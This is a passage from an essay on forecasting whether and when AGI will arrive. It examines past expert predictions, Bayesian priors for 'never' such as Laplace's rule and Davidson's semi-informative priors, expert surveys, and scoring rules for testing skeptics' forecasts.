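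Armstrong and colleagues note that by 2014 digital computers could also produce understandable translations of most passages and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. The language models of the 2020s handle the kind of ambiguity Dreyfus emphasised much better. He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he correctly identified.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's goals were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregarded this because they think a prediction should be judged by what the person wrote at the time, and they read the 1965 paper as strongly suggesting a limit. His remark about non-digital machines makes the paper's claim a route claim about digital computers. He was right about the route researchers were taking in 1965, which relied on explicit rules and symbols, but he extended the claim to digital computers in general,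 for which he had much less evidence.

Dreyfus deserves credit for his specific predictions. He said which problems would cause trouble and why, and those were the ones that did. Someone who simply answered "no" to every question about AI would not have identified them. His general pessimism deserves less credit, because it would have sounded the same whatever researchers had been about to achieve. A person who always says "no" is right for as long as nothing happens, just as someone who predicts a dry day in the desert every morning can have an excellent record and know nothing about weather. If Dreyfus had offered only that kind of pessimism, his success in the 1970s would show only that progress was slow.

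Dreyfus was a combative outsider and the Dartmouth group were experts with working machines, so in 1965 nobody could easily have told that he would be the better guide. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the experts should have become less certain and watched for the cycle Dreyfus described. They do not recommend believing outsiders in general, who are usually wrong.

### Recent forecasts with dates

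A claim that AI will not do something by a given date can be checked, and a few such claims already have been. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. Of the two who answered, one named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun whose meaning depends on common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a program has to work out what "it" refers to. Programs at the time scored between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years.

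A few months later, programs were close to 70%. They reached about 90% in 2019, apparently after the two years had ended. So the panellist seems to have been right, but would have been wrong if the date had been slightly later.

The economist Bryan Caplan often bet against bold claims, mostly at even odds, and at one point reported that he had won all 23 of his settled bets. In 2008, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. He won by a month, because Britain left on 31 January 2020. If he had bet that none would ever leave, he would have lost. In January 2023, he bet that no AI would earn top grades on his economics exams by 2029. About two months later, OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on one of them, and he said he would probably lose. His skepticism had worked very well on politics and economics but did badly on AI, though this is only one bet.

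The Forecasting Research Institute has larger samples of forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, it asked for the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions about world events, put it at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its newer panel is substantially underestimating progress.

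The four tournament questions are a small sample, and they were so closely related that one surge in AI's abilities could upset all the forecasts. They were also about tests, which developers work hard to pass. Still, they are the nearest thing to a fair sample of expert pessimism about AI, because the institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. People who predicted slow progress on specific tests in those years were mostly too pessimistic, including the experts, though their errors were smaller.

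In the same period, some predicted advances in AI have also failed to arrive on time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because programs would read scans better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Musk's forecast for 2025 also failed, on most readings. These forecasts concerned whole jobs or general intelligence, whereas the pessimists' failed forecasts concerned performance on tests, so a forecaster can underestimate how soon machines will pass an exam and still overestimate how soon they will replace the people who take it.

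Experts' long-range views about AI may also be less settled than they look. Yudkowsky discusses a 2017 survey of 352 researchers by Grace and colleagues. The survey asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than unaided workers, and they collectively gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. It asked others, chosen at random, when all occupations could be fully automated, and their figure was 121 years. The two questions describe nearly the same event. If a change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, an expert's statement that AGI is a century away should not carry much weight by itself.

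### What base rate the record supports

This evidence can't support a single figure for how often experts are wrong when they claim a technology will never happen. The famous cases were picked from claims that turned out to be wrong, and the graded lists contain promises that a technology would arrive. The scored denials about AI were all claims that something wouldn't happen by a given date, rather than that it would never happen.

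The present debate lacks a figure for the proportion of impossibility claims that have failed. To get one, a researcher would have to start with the claims. She could take every article in a few engineering journals from 1900 and, before looking up what happened, write down each statement that something cannot or will never be done, the reason the writer gave, and how confident he sounded. She would have other people check how she sorted the statements, then count how many had failed. The result would be only a lower limit, since some of the other claims could still fail, and it would describe only engineers in 1900.

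Even without that study, we know that such claims sometimes fail, including when they come from the best-informed people in a field and when they are made shortly before the event. The failure rate also seems to depend greatly on the reason behind the claim. Denials that followed from a mathematical proof or a heavily tested law, such as the Academy's four, have held up extremely well. Most of the well-known failures came from people who knew the methods of their day and could not see how those methods would ever be enough. A count of each kind would probably confirm this difference, although people are also more willing to call something a law when it has never failed them.

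Whether a denial of AGI rests on a well-tested law or on the limits of known methods therefore matters more than the average record of both kinds. Landgrebe and Smith would group theirs with the denial of perpetual motion, since they say it follows from the mathematics of complex systems. But the premise that connects their mathematics to machines has not passed tests comparable to those the conservation of energy has passed. Until it does, their claim is more like Newcomb's, which also looked like a demonstration to its author and also depended on what known methods could do. They could still be right, but the physicists' record of correct denials can't be counted as evidence for their claim.

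## Putting a probability on "never"

The record of past denials gives no base rate, so anyone who wants a probability for "never" has to construct one. The usual method is to treat "never" as one hypothesis among several, next to "soon", "this century" and "in some later century". A forecaster divides 100% among them before looking at the evidence and shifts the shares as evidence comes in. The simplest evidence is the wait so far. Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the Dartmouth project of 1956, and 70 years later most of them don't think anybody has built an AGI. (Those who think somebody has can skip the calculation, since for them "never" is already false.)

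### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable another sunrise is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. This gives a probability of (n+1)/(n+2), a formula now known as the rule of succession.

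The same reasoning works for years without AGI. Let q be the unknown chance that AGI arrives in any one year. For a given q, the probability of n years without it is (1−q)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of q gives

∫₀¹ (1−q)ⁿ dq = 1/(n+1)

In the same way, the probability of n+m years without AGI is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that the next m years will pass without AGI, given that n years already have:

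(n+1)/(n+m+1)

Under Laplace's rule, after 70 years of failure, the chance of failure next year is 71/72, or 98.6%. The chance of failure in every one of the next 70 years is 71/141, about 50%, and for the next thousand years it is about 7%. The chance approaches zero as the period gets longer. "Never" sets no end to the period, so the rule gives it a probability of zero, and would still do so after ten thousand years of failure.

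The problem is the starting assumption, which spreads probability evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1. This gives the single value q = 0 a probability of zero, and evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau show in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) that mathematicians noticed this early. In 1847, Augustus De Morgan worked out that if 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. He admitted that this conflicts with everybody's intuitions, and explained the conflict by saying that people usually know more than the count alone. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a clear example. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, yet by Laplace's rule the chance that it always holds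 would still be zero.

In an appendix he added to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that every strictly universal law has a probability of zero, and that scientists should therefore want something other than probable theories. On that view, "no machine will ever be an AGI" has a probability of zero, and so does the conservation of energy. Most people who use probabilities have preferred to change the starting assumption that leads to this result.

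### Giving "never" a share of its own

A person can reserve part of the prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence) for the exact hypothesis in question. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) credits this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who published it between 1919 and 1923. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane put it into a usable form in 1932. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes Jeffreys's later proposal to reserve one share for the hypothesis that every case has a property and another for the hypothesis that none does. If each case is a year and the property is that AGI arrives in it, the second hypothesis is that AGI never arrives.

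Haldane illustrated the method with a primrose that has twelve pairs of chromosomes. If two of its genes lie on different chromosomes, they separate in exactly half of the offspring on average. If they lie on the same chromosome, they separate in a smaller proportion, which could be almost anything below a half. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes about 11 times in 12, so Haldane assigned a probability of 11/12 to exactly one half and spread the remaining 1/12 over the lower values. If the genes then separated in 160 of 400 seedlings, the probability of exactly one half would fall from 92% to under 3%.

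Evidence can therefore still lower the probability of a hypothesis that was given its own share of the prior. Haldane could set the size of that share by counting chromosomes, but nobody has anything comparable to count for AGI.

The size of the share given to "never" matters a great deal if the rest of Laplace's assumption stays in place. Wagenmakers and colleagues start with even odds on a universal law and find that after n confirming cases its probability is (n+1)/(n+2). After 70 years without AGI, that makes "never" 98.6% probable, whereas Laplace's own assumption makes its probability zero. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities assumed at the start, in 1956.

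A general formula makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Let p be the share of the prior that "never" receives. Let S be the probability that AGI would not have arrived by now if it is going to arrive at some time. If AGI will never come, a wait of 70 years is certain, so

P(never, and none so far) = p × 1

P(some day, but none so far) = (1−p) × S

Nobody has built an AGI, so these two cases are the only ones left, and the new probability of "never" is its part of their total:

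p / (p + (1−p)S)

### Why the same wait supports different conclusions

If p is 10%, then out of 1,000 ways history might have gone after 1956, AGI never comes in 100 and eventually comes in the other 900. By 2026, all 100 histories in which AGI never comes are still possible. How many of the other 900 are still possible depends on S.

If all yearly chances were equally likely at the start, as in Laplace's rule, S is 1/71 and about 13 of the 900 histories remain. "Never" then accounts for 100 of 113 histories, or 89%. If the yearly chance was a constant 2%, S is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, so 219 remain and "never" rises to 31%. If someone in 1956 thought AGI would probably take centuries, and put only a tenth of the arrival probability in the first 70 years, S is 90%, so 810 remain and "never" rises from 10% to 11%.

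The years without AGI count against it only to the extent that people should have expected it by now. Laplace's assumption implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Nobody should have been that confident about such an ambitious project, and the 89% results mostly from that overconfidence. Assuming a constant 2% chance each year is less extreme, but it still implies an even chance of AGI by about 1990.

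Laplace's assumption also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, which a sensible method shouldn't do. If a forecaster counts the same 70 years as seven decades and treats every possible chance per decade as equally likely, S becomes 1/8 and the probability of "never" is 47%. If she counts them as 840 months instead, it is 99%.

Comparing only two hypotheses also makes "never" look too probable if it leaves out the view that AGI will arrive slowly. The failure of early forecasts is evidence for every view that did not predict early success, including the view that AGI will take another century. Suppose "never" starts at 10%, Laplace's version of "some day" at 45%, and the slow version, with S at 90%, also at 45%. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's version has fallen to about 1%, while "never" has risen to 20% and the slow version to 79%.

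Deniers can fairly complain that a believer may protect his belief by choosing a high S, saying only after the failure that he never expected AGI by now. People who shared the early optimism about AI should have moved a long way towards "never", or at least towards "much later". Someone making the calculation today doesn't have to adopt their expectations, but she needs a reason for her value of S other than that AGI has not arrived.

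More years without AGI would change these probabilities slowly. If the slow version put half of the arrival probability before 2100, the probability of "never" would rise from 11% to only 18% if AGI had not arrived by then.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thorough attempt to justify a value of S is Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

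Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% for the first year with a much lower figure, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is, in the simplest version of his model,

1/(N+n)

so the chance declines as failures accumulate, but slowly if it was small to begin with. Multiplying together the chances of failure in each year gives S = (N−1)/(N−1+n).

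To choose N, he looks at how often comparable things have happened. One comparison class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build, for which he lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. From several such classes, he estimates that 1/N is between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. With N at 300, S after 70 years is 299/369, or 81%, and a 10% share for "never" rises to 12%.

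Examples of feasible technologies are a reasonable guide to S, because S assumes that AGI will come eventually, but they are no guide to p. To estimate p, one would need to know how many of the goals that scientific fields have seriously pursued were never reached, and nobody has a good count.

Davidson started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and updated it on the failures to develop AGI up to 2020. It rises to 21% with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, to 23% with 1/300, to 29% with 1/100 and to 67% with 1/10. He finds the increase to 67% implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

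This part of his argument would not persuade a denier, who may find 67% plausible. A better reason to reject a first-trial probability of 1/10 is that it implies an even chance of AGI within nine years of the Dartmouth project, which is hard to defend for a machine that could do virtually any cognitive task.

For his overall forecast, Davidson averages several versions of the model and gives impossibility an initial probability of 10%, which he chose by intuition. His central estimates in 2021 were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. That leaves an 80% chance of no AGI by 2100, and most of it is the chance that AGI arrives later, because he initially gave impossibility only 10%.

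A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model, objects in a comment that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson concedes that it is unrealistic to treat research as a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success, but replies that one can ignore the trials and judge directly whether the resulting distribution of arrival dates looks reasonable. That seems enough for estimating S, which depends only on how much of the distribution falls before today.

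He also acknowledges a more serious limitation. His imaginary isolated person doesn't know what machines can do, so the model would give the same result even if the best programs of 2026 could only play draughts.

### Adding evidence about what machines can do

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable such evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose someone judges that the present range of machine abilities, from conversation to programming and mathematics, had a 50% chance of appearing by now if AGI will come later, but only a 10% chance if it never will. The ratio is 5 in favour of "some day", so they should divide their odds on "never" by 5. Etz and Wagenmakers mention that Alan Turing used likelihood ratios during the Second World War to work out letters in German Enigma messages.

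In the Laplace case, the odds on "never" after the 70-year wait are 7.9 to 1. Dividing by 5 gives 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 61%. The other cases work the same way.

| How arrival was expected, if AGI comes at all | S | "Never" after 70 years, starting from 10% | After evidence with a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every yearly chance equally likely | 1.4% | 89% | 61% |
| Constant 2% a year | 24% | 31% | 8% |
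| Davidson's model, first-trial probability 1/300 | 81% | 12% | 3% |
| A tenth of the arrival probability by now | 90% | 11% | 2% |

The ratio of 5 is only an example, and deniers and believers would dispute it. Landgrebe and Smith could defend a ratio close to 1 for high scores on public tests, because such scores would hardly surprise them. The ratio should be much larger for a high score on unfamiliar, renewed material, where they predict failure. Each side can fix the ratio by writing down how probable it thinks a result is before the result comes in.

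Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Five independent results with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 3,125. But if one improvement in training methods raised the scores on five tests, those scores amount to little more than one result.

Impressive machines are stronger evidence against "it cannot happen" than against "it could happen but won't". Suppose the 10% for "never" consists of 6% that AGI is impossible and 4% that it is possible but never built, because of cost, war or a lasting ban. Davidson's "impossible" leaves out most of that 4%, since he assumes that people keep putting more effort into AI. With S at 90%, and evidence five times more probable if AGI is possible than if it isn't, the probability that AGI is impossible falls to 1.4%. The probability that it is possible but never built rises slightly, to 4.6%, so the total for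 "never" is 6% rather than the 2% in the table. If the same evidence alarmed governments, it might make a ban more likely and raise the total further.

### Why a credence of zero can't change

Someone who is completely certain that AGI will never exist has set p at 100%. That leaves zero probability for "some day", and the formula becomes 1/(1 + 0 × S), which is 1 for every value of S, so no amount of indirect evidence can change that person's estimate.

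If an AGI then appeared, the formula would give him no new credence, because it would have to divide zero by zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that are false or true by logic alone. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the Moon is made of green cheese. It deserves a probability of perhaps one in a million, but not zero, because someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came back with cheese.

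Evidence can raise a very small probability, but not a probability of zero. A denier who is 99.9% sure of "never" has odds of 999 to 1. Five independent results, each five times as likely if "never" is false as if it is true, would lower his confidence to 24%.

A proof can justify a very high p, but a careful person would still stop short of 100%. A denier may claim Lindley's exception for his proof, but its conclusion is no more certain than its premises about brains and machines, and even Frege trusted axioms that turned out to be contradictory.

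Most people who say that AGI will never happen would presumably admit their mistake if AGI were built. If so, they never gave it a probability of exactly zero, whatever they said, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. It is therefore reasonable to ask them what probability they give it. Likewise, someone who gives "never" no probability could watch ten thousand years of failure and remain certain that AGI was coming. Laplace's rule has this fault because it gives "never" a probability of zero.

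### How surveys record "never"

The share of experts who say "never" depends heavily on what the survey asks, so surveys may not be a better source for p than one person's intuition.

The organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, polled the participants. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of the results. When asked for the earliest date by which machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of 123 people (41%) answered "never". Another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

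This is far above the 3.9% who said in the Cybernews survey of October 2026 that nobody can achieve AGI. Researchers' views may have changed by less than this difference. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many respondents were probably students and that respondents may have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness. A person could think that a machine will do every job and still deny that it will be conscious.

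Other answers from the same day are a reason for some caution. The organisers also asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 21% said "never". For the brain's architecture, 14% did. Not everyone answered every question, and building intelligence is a different task from understanding a brain, but someone quoting this conference could report that 41%, 21% or 14% of experts said "never", depending on the question they chose.

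Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, including participants in two sets of conferences and the most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

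Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) for the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% mark. Someone who ticks "never" for the 90% mark is less than 90% confident that the machines will come by any given date, however late. She must therefore give "never" more than 10%, but she could still think that the machines will probably come, so it would be wrong to report that 16.5% of these experts thought it would never happen.

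On this reading, the three figures show how p varied among respondents. About 1% gave "never" a probability above 90%, about 4% put it above 50%, and about one in six put it above 10%. The rest put it at 10% or less, if they understood the question and answered consistently. Their consistency is doubtful, because in another part of the survey 17.8% ticked a statement that no method will ever contribute to building such machines.

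Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median year for the 50% mark, which was 2040, but it matters for the 90% mark, where the median was 2075. Counting the 28 people who ticked "never" as later than everybody else moves that median past 2075, because the middle respondent of all 170 is roughly 60% of the way through the list of those who named a year. Müller and Bostrom also had respondents assume that science would continue undisturbed, which excludes war and economic collapse, two reasons why AGI might be possible but never built.

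### Reading a median that has a condition attached

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports separate forecasts of whether AGI will come and when. Its panel made these forecasts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

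It is tempting to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, and the institute's own heading for the result invites that reading because it leaves out the condition. But the 50% applies only if the panel agrees on AGI before 2100, which has a probability of 80%. The chance by 2050 is therefore

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%. By the same arithmetic it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The date by which the overall chance reaches 50% must fall between 2050 and 2065, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 2057. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047, so for them the chance by 2047 is about 40%.

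These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate lists of answers. Suppose a panel has three members. One gives AGI a 100% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 20% chance of coming by 2050. Another gives 80% and 50%, and the last gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each member's two answers first gives 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The institute would have to do the same with its own panel's answers to find the real figure.

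The remaining 20% covers more than "never". It includes cases in which AGI arrives after 2100, cases in which the panel can't agree, and cases in which a machine has the abilities but falls outside the institute's definition because it costs more than five times as much as human labour. Davidson's forecast suggests that the probability of AGI arriving after 2100 can be much larger than the probability of "never". So the median expert's probability for "never" is probably well below 20%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below. The institute has also said that its experts seem to underestimate progress, which is more reason to doubt the dates than the 80%.

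### Can anyone give future knowledge a probability?

All these calculations assume that it makes sense to put a probability on people discovering how to build AGI. Popper gave an influential reason to doubt this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends on what people come to know, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

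The physicist David Deutsch extended this to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In Russian roulette, a player knows the possible outcomes and can work out how likely each one is. When an outcome depends on knowledge that nobody has yet created, people don't know what the possibilities are, so they can't assign probabilities to them. He calls claims to foresee such outcomes prophecy. Deutsch thinks the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible, but if he is right about probabilities, p and S have no values to estimate.

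Forecasters reply that one can predict that somebody will solve a problem without predicting the solution. The head of a drug company may reasonably expect at least one of forty trials to succeed without knowing which molecule will work or why. On this view, a credence describes the forecaster's uncertainty rather than a chance that exists in the world. Other people can check whether her forecasts are calibrated, including those about discoveries.

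Deutsch could answer that the drug company has a long record of similar trials, whereas the first AGI would be a one-time event. That is a good point, and it explains why Davidson's comparison classes are so weak. But people still have to make decisions, even if they refuse to give a number. A ministry that plans its schools as if AGI will not come in the next 30 years is treating the probability as low. Writing down a number at least lets colleagues challenge it.

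The objection also counts more heavily against "never" than against a moderate probability. If nobody can foresee what people will discover, nobody can know that they will not discover how to build AGI. An argument for "never" avoids this problem only if it does not depend on future knowledge, for instance if it claims that a law of nature rules AGI out. Someone who concludes that AGI will never be built merely because they see no way to do it is making the kind of prophecy that Popper and Deutsch warned against, and so is someone who is sure that a way will be found by 2035.

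Popper and Deutsch are right that no formula supplies p or S, and a single figure such as 12% looks more exact than it is, so a range is better. With p from 2% to 30% and S from 50% to 95%, the chance of "never" after 70 years is between 2% and 46%. Evidence five times as likely under "some day" as under "never" would lower that to between 0.4% and 15%. Other people may defend wider limits, but confidence in "never" needs a basis. With S at 50% and no other evidence, someone who is now 95% sure of "never" must have been about 90% sure in 1956, before anyone had tried to build AGI.

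## Turning skepticism into forecasts that can fail

Nobody will live to see a 95% credence in "never" proved right. But someone who holds it usually also has beliefs about what machines will fail to do in the next few years, and other people can test those. They can ask him what his theory rules out before AGI arrives, agree with him on a date and resolution criteria (the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true), and then ask him for a probability.

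### Finding something the theory rules out

Farsight's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* is an interview with Erik Larson, a computer scientist who thinks that present methods cannot lead to AGI. The interviewer raised a common complaint, that whenever computers get better than us at something, we say it has nothing to do with intelligence. Larson answered that machines still could not fully understand language or find their way through changing surroundings such as rural roads. He said he would be convinced that an AI was intelligent if it passed a legitimate test of language understanding.

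One of his examples was specific enough to fail. He said a language model would not grasp the difference between "me riding a horse and a horse riding me", and current models explain it easily. But he set no date and didn't say what test would count, so he can still reply that explaining a sentence is not the same as understanding it.

A question can help us decide between a skeptic and a believer only if their answers differ. Suppose a machine will take a hard exam in 2028, and the believer gives it a 60% chance of passing. If the skeptic also says 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, so the result favours neither of them. If he says it could go either way and gives a pass 50%, a pass favours the believer by 60 to 50, and a failure favours the skeptic by 50 to 40. Someone who began undecided between the two views would give the skeptic's view 45% after a pass or 56% after a failure,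 so she would have learned very little.

If the skeptic says 5%, a pass favours the believer by 12 to 1, and a failure favours the skeptic by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1. The onlooker's confidence in the skeptic would fall to 8% after a pass or rise to 70% after a failure. The skeptic can gain more this time because he has risked more. If someone says that his view fits anything AI may do in the next twenty years, neither the successes nor the failures of machines in that time can count as evidence about it.

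Most of the work in writing criteria is finding cases that neither side wants to count. When the economist Moll and the philosopher MacAskill bet on economic growth at odds of 1 to 4, they settled several of these cases in two days on the social network X (Moll and MacAskill, 2026). They agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession would not count. They also agreed that "per capita" refers to humans only, presumably so that AI systems could not be counted as part of the population.

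The probability has to be a number, because phrases such as "remote possibility" mean different things to different people, as Fermi's listeners found.

### Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as a dated question

Landgrebe and Smith predict from their theory that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because most twenty-word sentences are new and language models answer them sensibly. They must mean novelty in a stronger sense, probably unfamiliar kinds of material or situations that change while the machine is working.

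They think the failure is already obvious, and cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models did badly on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But that puzzle appears in many textbooks, so the study is better evidence that models struggle with long solutions than that they struggle with unfamiliar material. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what they describe, because its games are unfamiliar, and Astra scored 62.7% on it in the standard harness. They could fairly answer that each game keeps the same rules from start to finish.

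A question that captures their prediction might be:

> Before 1 January 2029, will one AI system do at least as well as the median trained person in four consecutive quarterly rounds of a test that contains only tasks newer than the system?

An independent institute would run the rounds in 2027 and 2028. Developers hand over their systems at the start of a quarter and can't alter them afterwards. The institute's writers prepare 200 tasks in ten fields only after the handover, using material that did not exist before it, such as last week's court ruling, an unreleased program or a newly invented game. In half the tasks, something changes partway through; for example, a customer wants something different or a tool stops working. Before each round, the institute replaces two of the ten fields at random to make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test.

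Fifty people trained in each field do the same tasks with the same tools and the same amount of time. Their scores also help with a problem that Landgrebe and Smith noticed in SWE-bench Pro, where the new tasks were harder as well as unfamiliar. The institute publishes the tasks after each round and reuses some in later rounds for comparison. If people who have seen neither the old tasks nor the new ones do equally well on both, the two sets are about equally hard, so any extra drop in a machine's score on the new tasks comes from their novelty.

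| Result by the end of 2028 | What it would mean for the prediction |
|---|---|
| One system passes four rounds in a row | The prediction has failed |
| Systems do well on published tasks and much worse on new ones, while people do equally well on both | Strong support |
| Systems match people where conditions stay the same but not where they change | Support for the argument about changing conditions, but not for the broader claim about unseen material |
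| Systems do badly on published and new tasks alike | Little support, since the machines may simply be weak |
| No system passes four rounds, but the gap between machines and people shrinks each time | The prediction survives, with less reason to expect it to last |

Landgrebe and Smith have not given a probability. Suppose they gave the system a 3% chance of success, and a believer gave it 60%. A reader who now sees a 30% chance that Landgrebe and Smith are right about unfamiliar material would lower that estimate to 2% if a system succeeded and raise it to 51% if none did. Neither result would settle whether AGI will ever exist.

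Before the first round, Landgrebe and Smith would have to say whether a pass would count. They doubt that anyone can design a test of reliability that developers won't learn to game. If they think machines could pass this test by gaming it, they should put the probability of a pass much higher than 3%, and a failure would then be weaker evidence for their view.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true credence. Forecasters mostly use the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

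| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Under either rule, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. A skeptic who believes the probability is 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if he says 20%, and 0.20 if he says 0% to sound firm.

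The Brier score hardly distinguishes "impossible" from "very unlikely". If the event happens, forecasters who said 0%, 0.01% and 1% all score close to 1, the worst possible score. The logarithmic score separates them sharply and gives the forecaster who said 0% an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes could offset. It is therefore the better rule for testing people who say "never".

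Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster also gains little from extreme confidence. For each year without AGI, someone who gave it a 0.01% chance scores about 0.01 better than someone who gave it 1%. In the year AGI arrives, the first forecaster scores 4.6 worse, and would need about 460 years without AGI to make up the difference.

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would have a logarithmic score of 3.8 on that question, where lower is better, and the AI experts, who said 8.6%, would have 2.5. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.7. Events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen, so a skeptic needs to answer many questions before anyone can tell whether he is calibrated.

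### Questions that cannot resolve soon

A claim that a technology will never happen can be proven false if the technology appears, but without a deadline it can never be confirmed. A website that tracked a hundred such claims could record the ones that failed but would have to leave the rest open, however good the reasons behind them were.

A denier who wants credit for being right can replace "never" with a series of dated forecasts. He might give AGI a 0.5% chance by 2030, 1% by 2040 and 2% by 2100, and be scored at each date. But the scores would not be independent, because an AGI in 2029 would make him wrong on all three questions. A run of successes on questions like these is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

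Where even the first date is too far away, forecasters use intermediate indicators, which are earlier events that should change the probability of the later one. The denier makes conditional forecasts, each of which holds only if a stated condition is met. Suppose he gives AGI a 5% chance by 2040. He says he would raise this to 15% if a system passed the test of new tasks by 2029, and lower it to 3% if none did. These numbers commit him to a probability x for the pass:

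15x + 3(1 − x) = 5, so x = 1/6

or about 17%. If he also says that a pass has only a 2% chance, his numbers contradict each other, and he can find that out today. An indicator may still turn out to have little to do with the final question. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, until Deep Blue won without it.

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed another method, reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters and is scored on how close she comes. If she expects that group to weigh the evidence carefully, her best guess at its median is the forecast she reaches by weighing the evidence carefully herself. On questions whose answers later became known, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

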